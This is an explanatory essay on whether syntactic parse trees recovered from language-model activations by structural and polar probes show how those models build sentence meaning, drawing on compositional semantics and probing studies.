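# Do the parse trees found in neural networks reflect how the networks compose meaning?

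## How can a sentence's parse tree differ from the steps that build its meaning?

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure. It shows which words form phrases together, or which word depends on which. Early programs for processing language had built-in parsers. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971), for example, parsed English sentences into subject, verb and object before turning them into commands for a simulated world of blocks (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Today's language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. They have no built-in parser, but researchers can still recover something close to a parse tree from the numbers inside them.

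A sentence's grammatical form can differ from the steps that build its meaning, whether or not a neural network is involved. So a parse tree found in a network may show how the network works out what the sentence means, but finding the tree doesn't prove that it does.

### Two kinds of tree and three sentences

A constituency tree groups words into phrases. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, prints the textbook kind: a few rules, such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase", and the tree those rules yield for "John gave a drink to Mary". Similar rules bracket a shorter sentence like this:

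[ [The actor] [thanked [the chef]] ]

Each pair of brackets encloses a constituent, a group of words that forms one phrase and so one node in the tree. "Thanked the chef" is a constituent here, but "actor thanked" isn't.

A dependency tree links each word directly to the word it depends on, without grouping words into phrases. "Actor" and "chef" both depend on "thanked", and each "the" depends on its noun. The links can have labels such as "subject" and "object".

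Three sentences will serve as test cases throughout:

1. The actor thanked the chef.
2. The chef thanked the actor.
3. The chef was thanked by the actor.

Even in simple English, two sentences can have the same parse tree but different meanings, or different trees but the same meaning. Sentences 1 and 2 have the same form and words but describe different events, while sentences 1 and 3 differ in form but describe the same event.

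The dependency trees show this more clearly. Suppose we remove the labels and directions from the links and use a scheme that attaches "by" to the noun after it, as the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme does. Then "thanked" is linked to both "actor" and "chef" in all three sentences, and the links don't show who thanked whom. To determine that, we need either the labels or the word order together with the form of the verb.

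### Building a meaning rule by rule

The standard account of how sentences get their meanings goes back to the logician Richard Montague, who around 1970 analyzed English with the tools logicians use for artificial languages. Its central principle, compositionality, is that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how the syntax combines them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) explains, every syntactic rule therefore needs a corresponding semantic rule that computes the meaning of the new phrase. For example, if "walk" means the set of those who walk and "sing" means the set of those who sing, the rule that forms "walk and sing" needs a semantic rule that takes the intersection of the two sets.

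For most phrases the partner rule is function application, in which one part's meaning is a function and the other's is its input. In sentence 1, let "chef" and "actor" stand for properties, and let "the" be a function from a property to the one individual in the situation who has it. The verb takes two individuals, so its meaning is a function with two slots, λy.λx.thank(x, y), where each λ marks a slot. The first individual supplied fills y, the one thanked, and the second fills x, the one thanking.

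- "the" applied to "chef" gives an individual, c.
- "thanked" applied to c gives λx.thank(x, c), the property of having thanked the chef.
- "the" applied to "actor" gives an individual, a.
- "thanked the chef" applied to a gives thank(a, c), which is true if the actor thanked the chef.

Each of these steps is a composition operation, and the ordered set of them is the sentence's semantic derivation. The order is only partial, because the actor can be identified before or after the chef. But the tree requires the meaning of "thanked the chef" to be built before the meaning of the whole sentence, since the last step uses it as an input.

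Applying the same operations to sentence 2, with the two individuals swapped, gives thank(c, a). Janssen likewise observes in *Compositionality* that the parts of "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" don't determine the meaning alone, so the rule that combines them has to contribute.

For simplicity, we can treat "was thanked by" in sentence 3 as one unit that takes the thanker first, λx.λy.thank(x, y). It combines with "the actor" to give λy.thank(a, y), the property of having been thanked by the actor. Applying that property to the chef gives thank(a, c), the same result as for sentence 1. But the derivation of sentence 1 has a different intermediate result, the property of having thanked the chef. Someone who checks only whether a system ends up with the right thanker and recipient can't tell which of the two derivations it used, or whether it used either.

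### When one form hides two structures

So far each derivation has run along the constituency tree node by node. Other sentences are less obliging.

A tree that records only the visible grouping of words gives the same shape to the famous pair "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please". An essay in The New York Review of Books on the linguistics of Noam Chomsky points out that the two sentences look alike in grammar, since each has a noun, copula, adjective and infinitive in that order. But in the first John does the pleasing, and in the second others please him, so "John" is the object of "please" even though it comes at the start of the sentence.

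Chomsky's grammar of the mid-1960s dealt with such cases by giving every sentence two structures. The deep structure determines what the sentence means, the surface structure determines how it sounds, and rules called transformations turn the first into the second. Chomsky revealed differences hidden by the surface structure by putting part of a sentence into the passive. "The actor expected the chef to thank the waiter" and "The actor persuaded the chef to thank the waiter" look the same on the surface, apart from the verb. "The actor expected the waiter to be thanked by the chef" is true in exactly the same cases as the first sentence. But "The actor persuaded the waiter to be thanked by the chef" is not equivalent to the second, because the actor has now persuaded the waiter instead of the chef.

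Chomsky soon revised his earlier theory. In *Deep Structure, Surface Structure and Semantic Interpretation*, he argued that surface structure also contributes to some aspects of meaning. One of these is scope, which is the source of the next puzzle.

"Every student read a book" has two readings. On one, each student read some book or other. On the other, there is a single book that all of them read. If Ann read only *Emma* and Ben read only *Dracula*, the first reading is true and the second false. In logical notation:

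- ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))
- ∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

No word in the sentence is ambiguous, and there is no syntactic argument for giving it a second constituent structure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of the parallel sentence "Every man loves a woman". Montague gave the sentence one constituency tree but two derivations. The first combines "every student" with "read a book". The second forms "Every student read it₁", where "it₁" is a placeholder, and then applies a rule that replaces the placeholder with "a book". The semantic rule paired with this one gives "a book" scope over everything else. Both derivations produce the same word order and the same bracketing. Drawn as a tree, the second derivation is larger than the constituency tree because it includes a placeholder that is later replaced.

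Many linguists disliked the placeholder. The philosopher Francis Jeffry Pelletier complained that such devices have no motivation except to rescue compositionality. Some have tried to deny the ambiguity by proposing that the grammar gives only the weaker reading and that listeners infer the stronger one from context. This works badly for "Every woman loves one man", because neither reading follows from the other. Another option is to store a noun phrase's meaning and retrieve it later in the derivation, with the stage of retrieval determining its scope. A more recent option is to raise noun-phrase meanings to a more abstract level, with different levels giving different scopes.

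The encyclopedia replies that Pelletier's objection assumes a direct link between meaning and constituent structure. Montague never assumed one; for him the derivation is the input to meaning, and several derivations may produce the same constituent structure. This seems right as a defence of compositionality, but it limits what we can learn about meaning from trees. A dependency tree over the visible words cannot represent extra information such as a store, a placeholder or a raised meaning. Finding the tree of "Every student read a book" inside a network would not show which reading the network had arrived at, or the steps it took to get there.

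### Is syntax a separate thing at all?

These cases fit a distinction that the logician Haskell Curry drew in 1961 between phenogrammatics, which is language as it appears, and tectogrammatics, which is language as it is built. Muskens's *New Directions in Type-theoretic Grammars* describes how later grammars made this distinction exact. The grammar defines an abstract structure, and two mappings convert it part by part, one into a bracketed string of words and the other into a meaning. For the one-woman reading of "Every man loves a woman", the abstract structure has "a woman" on the outside and the rest within it. The first mapping still produces the ordinary surface tree, with "a woman" inside the verb phrase, while the second produces the formula in which "there is a woman" comes first. Sentences in different languages can also have the same abstract structure but look different. In an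 analysis by the linguist David Dowty, English "John hits Mary" and Japanese "John-ga Mary-o butta" share one underlying structure, in which the verb combines with Mary before John is added.

Mark Steedman, who developed combinatory categorial grammar, goes further and drops the idea of an independent syntactic structure. On his view, a sentence's syntactic structure is just the record of how its interpretation was built. In this grammar, a transitive verb has the category (S\NP)/NP, which means it combines with a noun phrase to its right and then one to its left to form a sentence. Paulson, De Santo and Rawski explain in *A Feature-Driven Tensor Semantics for Minimalist Grammars* that an expression's syntactic category entirely determines its semantic type, so every combining step is both syntactic and semantic. Steedman (2023) extends the approach to displaced phrases, such as the "what"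 in "What did Alice eat?", and tries to account for them without making discontinuity an operation of the theory.

In Steedman's grammar, a sentence with only one reading can have several legitimate derivations. The usual constituency tree matches one of them, so finding that tree is not enough to tell how the meaning was built. Besides function application, the grammar has a rule that turns a noun phrase into a function that takes a verb phrase as its argument (type-raising) and a rule that chains two functions together (composition). In "the actor thanked the chef", these rules let "the actor" and "thanked" combine first, into λy.thank(a, y). Adding "the chef" then gives thank(a, c), the same meaning as the usual order.

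The opposing view is that syntax is a level of representation in its own right, with categories and rules that don't reduce to meaning. One standard kind of evidence is that near-synonyms can differ in grammar. "Likely" and "probable" mean much the same, but we can say "The actor is likely to leave" and not "The actor is probable to leave". Sentences can also be well formed but make no sense, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Subject-verb agreement is mixed evidence for this view. Boleda notes that English allows "A group of students are crossing the street", where the plural verb agrees with the many people rather than the singular noun "group".

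Minimalist grammars, a formal version of Chomsky's more recent theories, show what a syntactic step without a semantic partner might look like. They have two operations. Merge joins two expressions, and move takes an expression already inside a structure and shifts it elsewhere. Paulson and colleagues attach meanings to such a grammar so that each merge applies a function to its argument and each move leaves the meaning untouched. Their derivation of "What did Alice eat?" contains five merges and two moves. Two of its seven steps therefore do nothing to the meaning. (They add that linguists also credit move with fixing scope, so a fuller treatment couldn't always leave it idle.)

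Montague took an extreme position in this dispute, writing that he failed "to see any interest in syntax except as a preliminary to semantics". The dispute is still unresolved. In *A Program for Eliminating Syntactic Categories*, Elbourne (2024) proposes, as a hypothesis for future research, that semantic types could largely replace categories like noun and verb.

This dispute affects what we can conclude from finding a tree inside a network. If Steedman is right about language, and a network processes it as his theory describes, the network's syntactic steps are its semantic steps. If syntax is a separate level from meaning, a network could hold a complete and correct tree, use it for agreement and word order, and combine meanings in some other way.

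### Why "compositional" is too weak a claim

Calling a network compositional, without saying more, tells us almost nothing about it, for reasons that semanticists worked out well before modern language models.

Janssen proved a theorem that he labels "any language, any meaning". He showed that for any language whose sentences a computer program can list, and any computable assignment of meanings to those sentences, there is a grammar and a matching set of operations on meanings that together make the assignment compositional. His proof starts from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that rewrites symbols on a tape, which generates the language. He turns each of the machine's instructions into a grammar rule that operates on strings, with one final rule that deletes an end marker. He then uses the same rules, except the final one, as the operations on meanings, so the "meaning" of an unfinished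 expression is its own string of symbols. In place of the final rule, he uses an operation that computes the entire meaning of the sentence in a single step.

A system of this kind technically meets the definition of compositionality, even though it would process the three example sentences by leaving the words uninterpreted until the last step and then working out who thanked whom in a single operation.

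Janssen's proof changes the syntax. Zadrozny, in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, left the syntax alone and changed the meanings. He starts from any meaning function m whatever and defines a new one, μ, with two properties:

- μ(s.t) = μ(s)(μ(t)), so that the meaning of two joined expressions is always the first one's meaning applied to the second's;
- μ(s)(s) = m(s), so that the original meaning can always be got back.

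Zadrozny defines μ(s), the new meaning of an expression s, as a lookup table. One entry holds the original meaning of s, and every expression that might follow s has its own entry, which gives the meaning of the combination. This makes even idioms compositional. "High seas" has nothing to do with height, but the table for "high" can map "wall" to a tall wall and "seas" to open water. Zadrozny concludes that the usual definition of compositionality is "formally vacuous".

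Westerståhl (1998), in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality*, thinks semanticists learn nothing from such theorems. Compositionality fails when replacing part of an expression with something that has the same meaning changes the meaning of the whole. If no two expressions have the same meaning, this can't happen. One can therefore guarantee compositionality much more simply than Zadrozny does, by letting the new meaning of each expression be the pair of the expression itself and its old meaning. Nobody would take this as a discovery about language, and Westerståhl thinks the harder proofs show no more. Lappin and Zadrozny (2000), in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning*, disputed such criticisms, and a central issue was how to treat synonymous expressions. Janssen denies that his theorem makes the principle empty. The theorem assumes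 that a meaning function is already given, but the hard part of semantics is finding one, and he regards compositionality as a method for that search.

All of them can accept the practical moral, which Zadrozny himself draws: the principle gets its bite from limits on the permitted operations. His example is decimal numerals. One grammar builds a numeral by adding a digit on the right, so that 407 is 40 followed by 7. The value of the whole is then ten times the value of the first part plus the value of the second, and that one simple formula covers every numeral. The other grammar adds digits on the left, so that 407 is 4 followed by 07. Here Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the two values gives the right answer. It is easy to see why. The 4 has to count as four hundred, which depends on how many digits come after it, and the value of "07" has lost that information. ("7" and "07" have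 the same value, but "47" and "407" don't.)

The same strings with the same meanings therefore allow a simple compositional account under one bracketing but not under another, so the claim that a system combines meanings along a particular tree can be false. But if the meaning of each numeral includes its length as well as its value, the second grammar has a sensible rule again: multiply the digit by ten once for each digit in the remaining numeral, then add that numeral's value. Network vectors can easily hold such extra information. A claim about how a network composes meaning therefore has to state in advance what counts as the meaning of a part and which operations may combine the parts.

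### Three claims about a network

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. In the Transformer, the design behind virtually all modern language models according to Millière, each layer does this partly by mixing in information from other tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the hidden states, while the network stays fixed. With a structural probe, for example, researchers look for distances between word vectors that match distances in the dependency tree. An intervention is a change that researchers make to the hidden states while the network runs, to see how its output changes.

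The network computes a vector for each token at each layer. A parse tree has a node for the phrase "thanked the chef", but the network has no vector set aside for it. If the network represents the phrase's meaning, researchers have to find out where.

With these terms, "the network has parse trees" splits into three claims:

- **Readable:** a probe can predict the tree from the hidden states.
- **Used:** the network's output depends on the tree information in the hidden states, so that altering the information alters the output in the way one would expect.
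- **Followed:** the network combines meanings in the order the tree gives. For sentence 1, some part of its state stands for "thanked the chef", an operation of a specified kind computes that part from the states for "thanked" and "the chef", and the meaning of the whole sentence depends on the result.

A probe may be able to read a parse tree from a network's vectors even if the network doesn't use that tree. A parser can usually work out the tree from a sentence's words and their order, so any vectors that preserve both also contain the tree implicitly, and a powerful enough probe could do the parsing itself. Even where the network has computed something tree-like, later layers may not use it. Boleda makes the related point that earlier techniques such as probing could show *that* networks encode syntax, but not *how*. She looks instead for evidence that small parts of the network are causally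 involved in handling a particular construction, which requires intervening on the network.

A network can also use a parse tree without composing the meaning of each phrase in it. Suppose a network has to continue "The actor who thanked the chefs" with "is" or "are". If an intervention on the tree information makes "chefs" look like the subject and the network switches from "is" to "are", then it uses the tree, at least for agreement, but it need not have computed what "thanked the chefs" means. This can also happen when the task is about meaning. A network might use the tree to identify "actor" as the subject of an active verb and "chef" as its object, then put both into thank(a, c) in a single step. An intervention that swapped subject and object would then correctly swap who thanked whom, even though the network never had a state for "thanked the chef".

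To test the third claim, researchers have to choose a specific class of operations, because no result could refute a lookup table or a pairing of each phrase with its own meaning. Paulson and colleagues, building on earlier work by Maillard and others, describe a class that suits vectors. A transitive verb is a three-dimensional array of numbers. Combining it with its object's vector sums away one dimension, and combining the result with the subject's vector sums away another, leaving a vector for the sentence. If a network worked like this, "thanked" would contribute the same array in sentences 1 and 2, and the two-dimensional array for "thanked the chef" would be the same whether an actor or a waiter did the thanking. Real networks may well compose meanings by some other operation, so a failure here would refute this version of composition but not composition in general.

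## How are parse trees read out of a network's activations?

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known tool for reading a parse tree out of a network. A tree is a set of links that either exist or don't, while a network holds only lists of numbers. Hewitt and Manning compared the two using distances, which can be measured in both.

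### From links to distances

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" is one link from "was", while "store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence. Given the distance between every pair of words, one can redraw the tree, except for the directions of its links, by joining the pairs at distance 1.

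If the distances between hidden states equalled the distances in the tree, we could read the tree straight off. But hidden states carry much besides grammar. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for a linear map, a matrix B, that picks out the part of each vector that matters for the tree. They want B to satisfy, as nearly as possible,

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = d(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words at the same layer, and d is their distance in the tree. The left side is the sum of the squared entries of B(hᵢ − hⱼ).

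Here is a toy version with made-up hidden states of three numbers each, for the three main words of "The actor thanked the chef":

- actor: (1, 0, 5)
- thanked: (0, 0, 2)
- chef: (0, 1, 9)

Suppose the third number records something unrelated to grammar, such as how common the word is. The squared distances between the vectors are 10 for "thanked" and "actor", 50 for "thanked" and "chef", and 18 for "actor" and "chef", which don't match the distances in the tree. If B drops the third number, the vectors become (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the squared distances become 1, 1 and 2, exactly as in the tree.

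Hewitt and Manning square the distance because it works better in practice, and the geometry may explain why. If every link has length 1 and is at right angles to every other link, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. Plain distances can't match the tree when a word has three or more neighbours. In "The chef was thanked by the actor", for example, Universal Dependencies links "thanked" to "chef", "was" and "actor", so any two of these three words are two links apart. To match that with plain distances, each pair would have to lie on opposite sides of "thanked", which is impossible for three points.

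To find B, Hewitt and Manning take sentences with known parse trees and minimise this loss by gradient descent, leaving the network itself fixed:

loss(B) = Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

For each sentence, the loss adds up the errors over all pairs of words and divides the total by the square of the sentence's length, because a sentence with twice as many words has about four times as many pairs.

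The distances will be somewhat off on a new sentence. Suppose they are 1.2 between "thanked" and "actor", 0.9 between "thanked" and "chef", and 2.4 between "actor" and "chef". Hewitt and Manning turn them into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here it consists of the links of length 0.9 and 1.2, so the tree is right although every distance is wrong. If the distance between "actor" and "chef" had been 1.1, the procedure would have linked "actor" to "chef" instead of to "thanked".

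The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of links in the annotated tree that also appear in the recovered tree, ignoring direction and type. The mistaken tree above contains one of the two correct links, so its UUAS is 50%.

### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning tested their probe on English newspaper sentences, mainly using BERT, a Transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. The smaller BERT-base reached a UUAS of 79.8% at layer 7, and BERT-large reached 82.5% at layer 15. Linking each word to the next one gives 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which passed word vectors through a network with random weights, reached 59.8%.

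These baselines address the worry that the probe does the parsing itself. The probe scored only 26.8% when given vectors for the words alone, with no information about context or position. Hewitt and Manning also found no gain from having B produce more than 64 or 128 numbers per word, although each hidden state in BERT-large has 1,024.

But UUAS depends on the probe as well as the network, and other probe designs extract more. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, found that a simple parser with equally few adjustable numbers beat the structural probe in seven of nine languages. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept B the same size but computed distances non-linearly. UUAS rose in all six languages they tried, including from 58.0% to 62.8% in English. (These figures aren't comparable with Hewitt and Manning's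 because they come from the last layer of a multilingual BERT and from other texts.) They take this as evidence that BERT encodes some syntax non-linearly. However, their new distance has a maximum, so the probe concentrates on words close together in the tree, which UUAS rewards. In English, the new probe's distances matched the overall ranking of tree distances slightly less well.

### What a perfect score would leave out

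Consider the three test sentences again, with their trees drawn in Universal Dependencies:

1. The actor thanked the chef.
2. The chef thanked the actor.
3. The chef was thanked by the actor.

In all three sentences, "thanked" is one link from "actor" and one link from "chef", and the two nouns are two links apart. A perfect structural probe would return 1, 1 and 2 each time, so we couldn't tell who thanked whom even with a UUAS of 100%. Sentence 3 has an extra link between "by" and "actor", but that only helps someone who already knows what "by" does in a passive.

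The distances also don't show the order of composition. The semantic derivation of sentence 1 adds "the chef" before "the actor", but both nouns are one link from the verb in the parse tree. Hewitt's blog post describes a parse tree as the order in which chunks of meaning combine, which would make it the same as the semantic derivation. A probe that recovers only distances can't test that idea.

The network's hidden states may well contain the missing information, distinguishing the thanker from the person thanked in a part of the vector that B discards.

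Hewitt and Manning also trained a second map, which recovers each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. Depth gives each link a direction, because the word nearer the root is the head, the word on which the other depends. Depth still doesn't distinguish the test sentences, because in all three "thanked" is the root, at depth 0, and both nouns are at depth 1.

### Adding direction and type

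Telling sentences 1 and 2 apart requires knowing the type of each link, such as "subject" or "object". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) designed the Polar Probe to recover these types in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Like Hewitt and Manning's probe, it uses distance to show whether a link exists, but it also uses the link's angle to show its type.

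With the toy vectors, "thanked" could be at (0, 0), with subjects always along the first axis and objects along the second. Sentence 1 would then have "actor" at (1, 0) and "chef" at (0, 1), and sentence 2 would have them the other way round. The squared distances would be 1, 1 and 2 in both sentences, but we could tell the sentences apart by which axis each noun lies on.

To find such a map, Diego-Simón and colleagues add a second term to the loss. They represent each link by the difference between the hidden states of its two words, and they compare two links by the cosine of the angle between them after mapping. The cosine is 1 for links that point the same way and 0 for links at right angles. The added term is

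average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where s and s′ are two links, and t is 1 if they have the same type and 0 if they don't. Minimising it lines up all the subject links with one another and turns them at right angles to the object links.

Classifying a new link starts with averaging the mapped training links of each type to get a typical direction for that type. The new link gets the type whose direction has the largest absolute cosine with it. The cosine's sign shows which word is the head, since swapping the two words reverses the link's vector.

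Their main measure is the labelled attachment score, the share of links that join the right words in the right direction and have the right type. On English web text, the score at layer 16 was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B. The last two are models that predict the next word. Llama-2's score was about 90% higher than the structural probe's labelled score for the same model, while UUAS was about the same.

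Diego-Simón and colleagues conclude that syntactic trees are "fully represented" in this way. That seems too strong, since the probe gets three or four links in ten wrong in some respect. Part of its success with types may also come from something simpler than a tree. Links of the same type tend to point in similar directions even in the raw vectors, probably, as the researchers note, because nouns cluster together and so do verbs. Still, the Polar Probe clearly improves on the raw vectors, and it falls to chance on a network with random weights. A follow-up, *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025), found that both probes are biased towards linking words that stand close together.

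Even a perfect Polar Probe would close only part of the gap between the tree and the meaning. It would separate sentences 1 and 2, because "actor" is the subject in one and the object in the other. But sentences 1 and 3 describe the same event with different labels, since "chef" is the object of the active verb and the subject of the passive one. To work out from the label "subject" who did the thanking, a system must also consider whether the verb is active or passive. Universal Dependencies has a more specific label for passive subjects, so a person or program reading the tree can easily work out who did what. But recovering that label wouldn't show that the network itself does so.

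### Which tree?

So far the distances have come from Universal Dependencies, or UD, which links content words directly and attaches words like "was" and "by" to them. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, or SUD, makes such function words heads. In sentence 3 it links "chef" to "was", "was" to "thanked", "thanked" to "by" and "by" to "actor". The distances then change:

| Sentence and scheme | thanked–actor | thanked–chef | actor–chef |
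|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, UD or SUD | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, UD | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, SUD | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The active and the passive therefore have matching distances only because of how UD treats function words. Hewitt and Manning used an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies, in which prepositions can come between a verb and a noun in the tree. In the blog post's example, "store" is four links from "was" because the path passes through "to". If "by" were treated the same way, "thanked" and "actor" would be two links apart.

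Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, tested which scheme fits networks better. They combined Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes to recover directed trees in 13 languages from multilingual BERT and ELMo, an older type of network. UD fit better overall. In BERT, its lead was 3 percentage points at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used all layers at once. The lead exceeded 10 points in some layers for Italian and Japanese, while SUD tended to fit better for Basque and Turkish in BERT's earliest and latest layers.

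The shape of the trees may explain UD's advantage. SUD trees are taller, because function words add extra steps between the root and the outermost words. Across languages, the increase in height from UD to SUD had a correlation of 0.82 with UD's advantage. Taller trees contain longer distances, which the probe may fit less well. SUD trees aren't harder to predict in general, since ordinary parsers that Kulmizev and colleagues trained on the same sentences did about equally well with both schemes (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD). UD's advantage therefore may not mean that BERT organises sentences in a way that is closer to their meaning, even though UD puts a verb next to the nouns that take part in the event.

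The choice of scheme affects what a probe's score can show about meaning, even if no scheme really fits networks better than the others. UD links content words directly, so its trees already contain some information about which words belong together in an event. A probe could score well on such a tree partly because the network associates verbs with the nouns that go with them in meaning. The score would then not be evidence about grammar alone, and it would be even weaker evidence that the network works out meaning from grammar.

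### When the parts of the tree appear

Composition happens in an order, but a probe trained on one layer shows only what researchers can read from that layer. *Derivational Probing* (2025) partly addresses this by measuring at which layers different parts of the tree become readable. It uses "derivation" to mean the build-up of grammatical links across layers, which may or may not match the semantic derivation.

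The method divides the tree in two. The small parts are the links inside phrases, such as "the" to "actor" and "the" to "chef" in sentence 1. The large part consists of the links between the main verb and its direct dependents, here "thanked" to "actor" and "thanked" to "chef". For every layer ℓ, the researchers train a structural probe on a weighted average of all layers up to ℓ, and compute the UUAS separately for each part of the tree. Call this score S(ℓ). They then calculate an "expected layer":

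E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by how much each layer improves the score. Suppose the UUAS for the links inside phrases starts at 40% and rises to 70%, 90% and 100% over three layers. The gains are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the expected layer is (1 × 30 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 10)/60, or about 1.7. If the UUAS for the links to the verb also starts at 40% but is 40%, 50% and 100% after the three layers, their expected layer is about 2.8.

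In single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, the links to the main verb had the highest expected layer in both BERT-base and BERT-large, for all four sentence types studied. The researchers call this pattern bottom-up because phrases emerge before the clause that joins them. In GPT-2, an early left-to-right model, the phrases and the clause emerged at about the same layers.

We would expect BERT's pattern if it first composed "the actor" and "the chef" and then combined them with the verb. But links inside phrases mostly join nearby words, so they may be easier to recover from early layers whether or not any composition takes place. The measure also groups the link from "thanked" to "chef" with the link from "thanked" to "actor", so it can't show whether BERT combines the verb with its object before its subject, which is the step that distinguishes the usual derivation from its alternatives.

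The study also connects timing with behaviour. The researchers gave BERT 1,000 pairs like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base scored the grammatical version higher in 984 pairs, and BERT-large in 983. Where BERT-base failed, the links to the main verb tended to appear too early, before the subject phrase had settled. Where BERT-large failed, they tended to appear too late. The researchers suggest that there is a best time for the large structure to form. This isn't good evidence for a best time, because there were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models showed opposite patterns. Nobody shifted the timing to see whether the errors changed, though these results give a reason to try it.

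### How often probes succeed

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of Transformer language models. In the probing studies that compared layers, the middle layers most often gave the best results. The evidence is narrow, since BERT and its variants account for 58% of all the results in the review, and 69% of the articles cover only English.

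Graichen and colleagues classified 147 probing studies by whether the researchers had recovered syntactic information, failed to, or found mixed results. The researchers reported success in 85% of the studies. This rate was similar across grammatical phenomena, even though the models' actual performance clearly differed between them. Graichen and colleagues caution that the 85% figure may partly reflect publication bias.

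## Do the recovered trees show grammar, or word meaning and word order?

A probe can recover a tree even if the network doesn't represent grammar, because the probe may do the parsing itself. It may also rely on word meaning and word order, which usually go along with grammar. For example, "thank" and "chef" are more likely to be linked than "evaporate" and "chef", and neighbouring words are often linked.

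### What a probe can memorise

A probe could label "walk" a verb just because it has learned that "walk" is usually a verb, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. It would then need to identify only the word, not its role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise in this way. A control task has the same kinds of answers as a real task, but the researchers assign the answers to words at random.

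Suppose the real task is to find each word's head in the dependency tree. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly give each word in the vocabulary one of three rules, which it keeps in every sentence: attach to yourself, to the first word, or to the last word. The draw might be:

- the: last word
- actor: itself
- thanked: first word
- chef: first word

In "The actor thanked the chef", the correct answers are then that "thanked" and "chef" attach to the first "the", "actor" attaches to itself, and both instances of "the" attach to "chef". These answers have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and recalling its rule.

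Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, using probes of different power. The linear probe and the bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, each have a single matrix to adjust. The others are small neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
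|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Head of each word, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word, hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The last probe learned the random rules slightly better than it learned English grammar. Its score of 92.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, although low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. Memorising facts about words can't fully explain the structural probe's results, because it did badly on vectors that represent each word without its context.

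Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this to predict their parts of speech.

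That explanation means the control score depends partly on how easily the probe can identify words from the network's vectors, when it was supposed to depend on the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this by repeating a control task on a network with random weights, where the control accuracy of all three probing methods dropped substantially. Selectivity is still a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy. But selectivity can't be used to tell whether a probe relies on real associations between words, like the one between "thank" and "chef", because the control answers are random.

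### Parsing nonsense

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed those associations by replacing the words with invented ones. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

They started with English web sentences whose trees were known. From a database of nonwords, they took one-syllable words that look like plausible English and added regular English endings. These replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs of the same grammatical form, such as plural nouns, while grammatical words like "the" stayed. For example, "The actors thank the chef" might become "The blicks thremp the snarb". The tree is the same, but nobody has seen "blicks" and "thremp" together before.

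Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). They trained two probes on ordinary sentences: the structural probe, and the simple parser that had beaten it in most languages in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*. They then tested both on the ordinary sentences and the nonsense versions.

The parser's UUAS fell by 15.4 points on average across the three models. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline whose vectors record only each word and its position.

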